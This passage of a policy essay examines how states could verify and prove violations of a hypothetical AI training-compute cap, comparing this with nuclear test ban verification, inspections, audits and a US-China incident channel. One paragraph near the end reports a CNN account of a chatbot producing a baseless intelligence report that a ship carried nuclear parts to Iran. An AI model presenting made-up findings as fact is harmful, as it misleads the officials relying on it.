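The estimate also depends on the assumed 40 per cent. The site would need 46 days at 25 per cent and 23 days at 50 per cent. Newer chips do more work for the same electricity, so the accuser would have to know which chips the site used. Seismologists have a similar problem when they estimate the yield of an explosion without knowing the rock around it.

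The accuser could learn from chip sales records what hardware the buyer had. Only a few companies design the most advanced chips, so their records cover much of the market. But many of those companies are American, so if the United States were the accuser, a third state would be relying on evidence from companies on one side of the dispute. Sales records also don't show what the buyer did with the chips.

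To show that a particular run exceeded the cap, the accuser would need a person or a record from inside the project. An engineer might know the exact number of operations. An intercepted message might mention it. Someone with access to the developer's network could copy the training logs, or could estimate the total with a standard rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. Training a model with 500 billion parameters, all used for every token, on 40 trillion tokens of text would have taken about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, 20% over the cap. The accuser could count the parameters from the model, but would probably need the developer's records to count the tokens.

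Publishing the model as proof would give everyone a copy of what the agreement was meant to prevent. Publishing only the logs would be safer, but digital files are easy to alter. The accused would presumably call the logs forgeries, as Iran did with the files from the stolen laptop.

Lawyers could disagree about whether a violation had occurred even if everyone accepted the facts. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further on tasks such as solving problems and writing code. An agreement would have to specify whether the cap covers this later training, failed runs, and the computing used to produce training data. If it didn't, the accused could admit what happened in its data centre and still deny a violation, much as a government might argue that a tiny contained chain reaction is not an explosion.

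### Why outside estimates go wrong

An accuser without inside sources would have to estimate the size of a training run from outside. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of the computing used to train its Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said some took far fewer and that many recent gains had come from better algorithms.

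If the hypothetical cap had been in force in 2026, a government relying on public estimates might have wrongly accused Anthropic of exceeding it. This is an inference. Outsiders can see what a model can do, and they could easily assume that a very capable one took a great deal of computing to train. An intelligence agency might know better, but other governments could not tell whether its figure came from a good source or from the same kind of guess.

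Financial data would not help much. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. On the same assumptions as before, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $140 million, or 1.4 per cent of the quarter's spending. Outsiders can therefore track the company's size fairly well and still know almost nothing about its largest training run.

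Only Anthropic could correct the estimates, because only it had the records. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the figures put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. A falsely accused state would face its own disclosure dilemma, because the records that would clear it would also help its competitors.

Anthropic's figures also raise doubts about whether a cap of this size would prevent much. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called them "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covered only most of the year's models, so the most powerful ones could still have taken more computing. Governments might respond by lowering the cap, and McCandlish said that since June Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10^25 operations.

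A lower cap would weaken the accuser's public evidence. If the cap were 10^25 operations, the 130-megawatt site would reach it in under three days, and a 10-megawatt site would reach it in a little over five weeks. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centres had more than 10 megawatts of capacity. Owning a data centre big enough to break the rule would therefore be very weak evidence that a state had broken it.

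Kaplan discusses another kind of limit, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed a month earlier. It would be based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Loss may indicate a model's abilities better than the number of operations does. But satellites and power meters cannot detect it, so a state that suspected a breach would depend entirely on insiders, intercepts, stolen files or the developer's cooperation.

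### Where nuclear testing is a good guide

AI training most resembles nuclear testing in that the same facility can be used for both permitted and forbidden activity. A data centre can serve customers one week and train a forbidden model the next, just as a chamber built for subcritical experiments could hold a forbidden test. An accuser with only satellite images and power data would therefore be in the position General Ashley was in in 2019, able to claim that the other state could break the rule but not that it had.

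The accuser might also stay silent for reasons unrelated to its sources. In a June 2026 essay, described in 龙's *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力*, Anthropic argued that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos. It added that a state would have a very strong incentive to cheat secretly, because whoever carried on while others paused might inherit the lead. If so, news of one violation could quickly lead to others. In Carnegie and Carson's model, an enforcer hides a violation when it can't make the violator stop and fears that bystanders will follow. An AI agreement might often meet both conditions.

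A government whose companies wanted to train larger models might also welcome weak intelligence about a rival as an excuse to stop observing the cap. Other governments would have the same reason to be suspicious as they did when Washington tied its charge against China to its own testing plans.

### Where the comparison misleads

The test ban has a shared sensor network, and an AI agreement would start without one. Independent bodies could check their records for the minute Christopher Yeaw gave for the alleged Chinese test, but nobody keeps a comparable record of the world's computing. If an accuser released the exact dates and location of a training run, outsiders could compare them only with pictures of a building and perhaps its electricity use. The kind of scrubbed disclosure that at least let outsiders confirm a tremor near Lop Nur would be even less useful for verifying a claim about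 AI training.

Evidence of a prohibited training run can also be easier to destroy than evidence of a nuclear test. An underground explosion leaves traces in the rock and in seismic recordings, but a developer can delete a training log in seconds, and would probably do so as soon as it learned of the accusation. The accuser would then lose its source and could also lose the evidence that inspectors were supposed to find, so it would have a strong reason to get inspectors to the site before saying anything in public.

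However, inspectors would have more time to catch a violation in progress. A nuclear explosion is over in an instant, but Baker and colleagues note that frontier AI development tends to take several months. Even on the test ban treaty's six-day timetable, inspectors could reach a data centre while a long training run was still going on. This advantage depends on the accuser acting quickly instead of waiting five years, as Washington did with its charge against China.

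A state accused of breaking an agreement on AI training would have a better excuse for refusing an inspection than a state that keeps inspectors out of a nuclear test site to protect military secrets. It could say that it is protecting a company's code, data and models, which may be worth billions of dollars and which an inspector could carry away on a small drive. This will often be true, so a refusal would be weaker evidence of guilt than it was when North Korea turned inspectors away in 1993. The European Union had the same difficulty with South Korea's shipbuilding costs.

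Unlike nuclear tests, AI models are commercial products, so the accuser's own companies may be competing with the accused. A successful accusation against a Chinese developer could remove a rival from the market, and some of the evidence might come from American companies that would benefit. When Anthropic called in June for the world to have the option of slowing AI development, critics suspected that it wanted to hold back its competitors, according to 龙. A government that repeated a company's evidence would face the same suspicion. Third states that use cheap Chinese models would have a further reason to doubt the accusation.

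A company may also break the cap without its government's knowledge. Only states have tested nuclear weapons, so proof of a test identifies who is responsible. For a training run, the accuser would have to show who ordered it, who owned the data centre, and whether officials knew. Showing what officials knew usually requires an informant or an intercept. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations on their territory. If they should have noticed a run and didn't report it, that failure would count against them. The accuser could then prove the government's part in the violation without publishing intercepted messages.

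The consequences of a violation could also be far larger. A secret nuclear test with a yield of a few pounds changes little, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is based on the view that a breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once". A government that believed this would have an enormous incrimination benefit and might sacrifice almost any intelligence source to gain support. It might also act on evidence it would consider too weak to accuse a state of nuclear testing. The paper's draft agreement would oblige members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop superintelligence development in states outside the agreement. If some governments read that as permission to use force, a mistaken accusation could start a war.

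### Can an agreement make secret evidence less necessary?

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements give secret intelligence a modest role. In 2024 Akash Wasil and colleagues sorted ten verification methods by how much access they require. National technical means need little or no help from the suspected state, while other methods depend on inspections or on monitoring features built into chips. Scher and Thiergart's survey also includes spies, whistleblowers and surveillance of communications.

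Baker and colleagues start from declarations. Organisations would confidentially report which large groups of chips they own and what they use them for, and a verifier would check that the reports were true and complete. The study describes six largely independent ways, or layers, of doing this:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that tap the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use
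- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The researchers designed each layer to be able to check the whole agreement by itself if fully developed. They note that governments have long experience with intelligence and could use it without anyone's permission. But they call intelligence more adversarial than the other methods and "harder for third parties to verify", and they are unsure how well it would work.

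The chip features, taps and sensors would change the disclosure dilemma, because the accused would have agreed to them. If a sensor in a data centre recorded a violation, the accuser would have no hidden source to protect. The secrets at risk would mostly belong to the accused. To protect those secrets, Baker and colleagues propose computers whose security both sides can confirm. These would process the developer's model, data and code, and perhaps output only a "pass" or "fail".

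A related technique, Confidential Computing, lets two parties feed encrypted information into a program that both have examined, without either seeing what the other supplied. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot project to run safety tests with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues discuss it as a way to test a model without showing the developer the questions.

It might also help an accuser protect its sources. Suppose an informant has told Washington that China started a training run on a certain day on 50,000 chips. Washington could enter those details, China could enter its sealed logs, and the program would report only whether they matched. China would not learn what Washington knew, and Washington would not see the rest of the logs. This goes beyond what the study proposes. It would fail if the logs were false, and China would still learn from a match that it had a leak.

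Baker and colleagues write that many of the verification technologies have yet to be built or tested against determined opponents, and they expect that existing versions of Confidential Computing could be hacked. Methods that depend on people need much less preparation. An agreement signed soon would therefore rely heavily on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, and the accuser would again have to choose between proving its case and protecting its sources.

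A less ambitious approach is to audit companies' records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job its chips perform and the chip-hours it used, then publish totals for different kinds of work. They think companies could cheat simple audits, but that additional measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent. That error may be acceptable for a rule about how companies divide their computing between research and serving customers. It would be too large to show whether one run exceeded a cap of 10^26 operations, because a run of that size could account for only 1.4 per cent of a quarter's spending at a company like Anthropic, by the earlier estimate.

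Secrecy has already limited what an outside audit of an AI company could publish. In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) gives the evaluators' main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other developers.

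Anthropic redacted the disclosure, but METR had the right to reveal this and to say whether any findings depended on the redactions, so readers could at least learn how much to take on trust. An AI agreement could give its inspectors the same right. But even with unusually good access, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic had invited METR in, and a state accused of breaking a treaty would presumably be less helpful.

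### Who would see the evidence, and who could demand an inspection?

Baker and colleagues examine how to verify an agreement, but not which organisation should do it. They mention two precedents from nuclear arms control. The IAEA inspects on behalf of many countries, while the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly. The choice between these approaches would largely determine who received secret evidence.

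If the two rivals checked each other's compliance, the accuser could only take its evidence to the accused. It would probably ask only about a particular place and period, since saying more might expose its source. Other states would learn little unless one side went public.

An international organisation could receive the evidence privately if it had a confidentiality system that governments trusted. It would also need people who understand how companies train the largest models. Many of those people work, or have worked, for the companies that the agreement would regulate, so either side could reasonably question their neutrality. The IAEA had less trouble finding neutral experts because nuclear scientists are spread across governments, universities and companies in dozens of countries.

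Under a procedure like the test ban treaty's, an accuser could demand an inspection, but a council would have to vote first, which would give the accused days to delete files. An AI agreement could instead let an inspection go ahead unless a large majority objected, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, or require companies to keep sealed records that they can't alter. Sealed records would help the accuser more, because warning the accused would no longer matter much.

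Routine visits might protect sources better than either. Baker and colleagues say that some monitoring equipment would need random inspections to check for tampering. If inspectors were already visiting data centres at random, they could add a suspicious one to the list without revealing that anyone had tipped them off. The accused might guess, particularly if the inspectors found something, but it couldn't be sure. Inspectors couldn't hide a tip-off this way at nuclear test sites, because the test ban treaty has no routine inspections.

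The study also suggests that a verifier could respond to ambiguous signs by asking for clarification, running a focused investigation, demanding more intrusive monitoring at one site, requiring a data centre to pause its work, or imposing a partial penalty. The early steps need little proof, so an accuser could start with almost no disclosure. A forced pause would cost the operator a great deal, and the accused could fairly ask to see some evidence before accepting one.

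To answer an accusation, the accused would need to know at least which site, period and rule were in question. It would not need to know who had raised the suspicion or why, as long as the organisation based its verdict on what inspectors found. Baker and colleagues write that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation and presume that it concealed a more serious one. Other states could see the refusal, so the accuser would not have to publish anything. But such a rule would be fair only if the inspectors could reliably protect trade secrets, because otherwise an innocent state might rather be found in breach than risk exposing its secrets.

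### A private line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China may soon have a way to discuss such suspicions privately. After a summit in Washington in late September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) shows that the two governments described the arrangement in nearly the same words, except that the White House now calls AI "super intelligence". The arrangement was not an arms control agreement, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the leaders finished their meeting without a formal agreement on AI.

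The purpose of the channel is still vague. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. According to 虎嗅's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), the two countries mainly disagreed over who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, and China did not want the United States to set the threshold alone. EconoTimes described the channel on 12 November, in *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, as still under development and meant for serious incidents involving each country's own models.

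Such a channel suits a government that wants to warn the other about its own accident. Accusations are different, and the two sides appear to have kept their existing ones out of the talks. 虎嗅 notes that the American trade representative said chip export controls were not on the agenda. It also notes that China took part less than three weeks after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. Leaving these disputes out probably helped the talks go ahead. If the governments later agreed on a cap, they would have to decide whether to let the channel carry complaints about it or to set up something like the confidential commission that Washington and Moscow created in 1972.

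Private questions would be most useful when the accuser was wrong. According to a CNN report retold by 虎嗅, an American intelligence analyst used an AI chatbot in the spring of 2026 to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst rechecked the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. If no one had caught the error, a call to Beijing might have prevented a confrontation, although Beijing would probably have denied the shipment even if it had been real.

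The same would apply to a suspected training run. If the developer were innocent, its government could answer the question with a few of the developer's records, and the matter might end there. But asking would alert a guilty developer while it still had time to delete the logs. Unless the agreement had already secured those records, a government with strong intelligence would have good reason not to ask.
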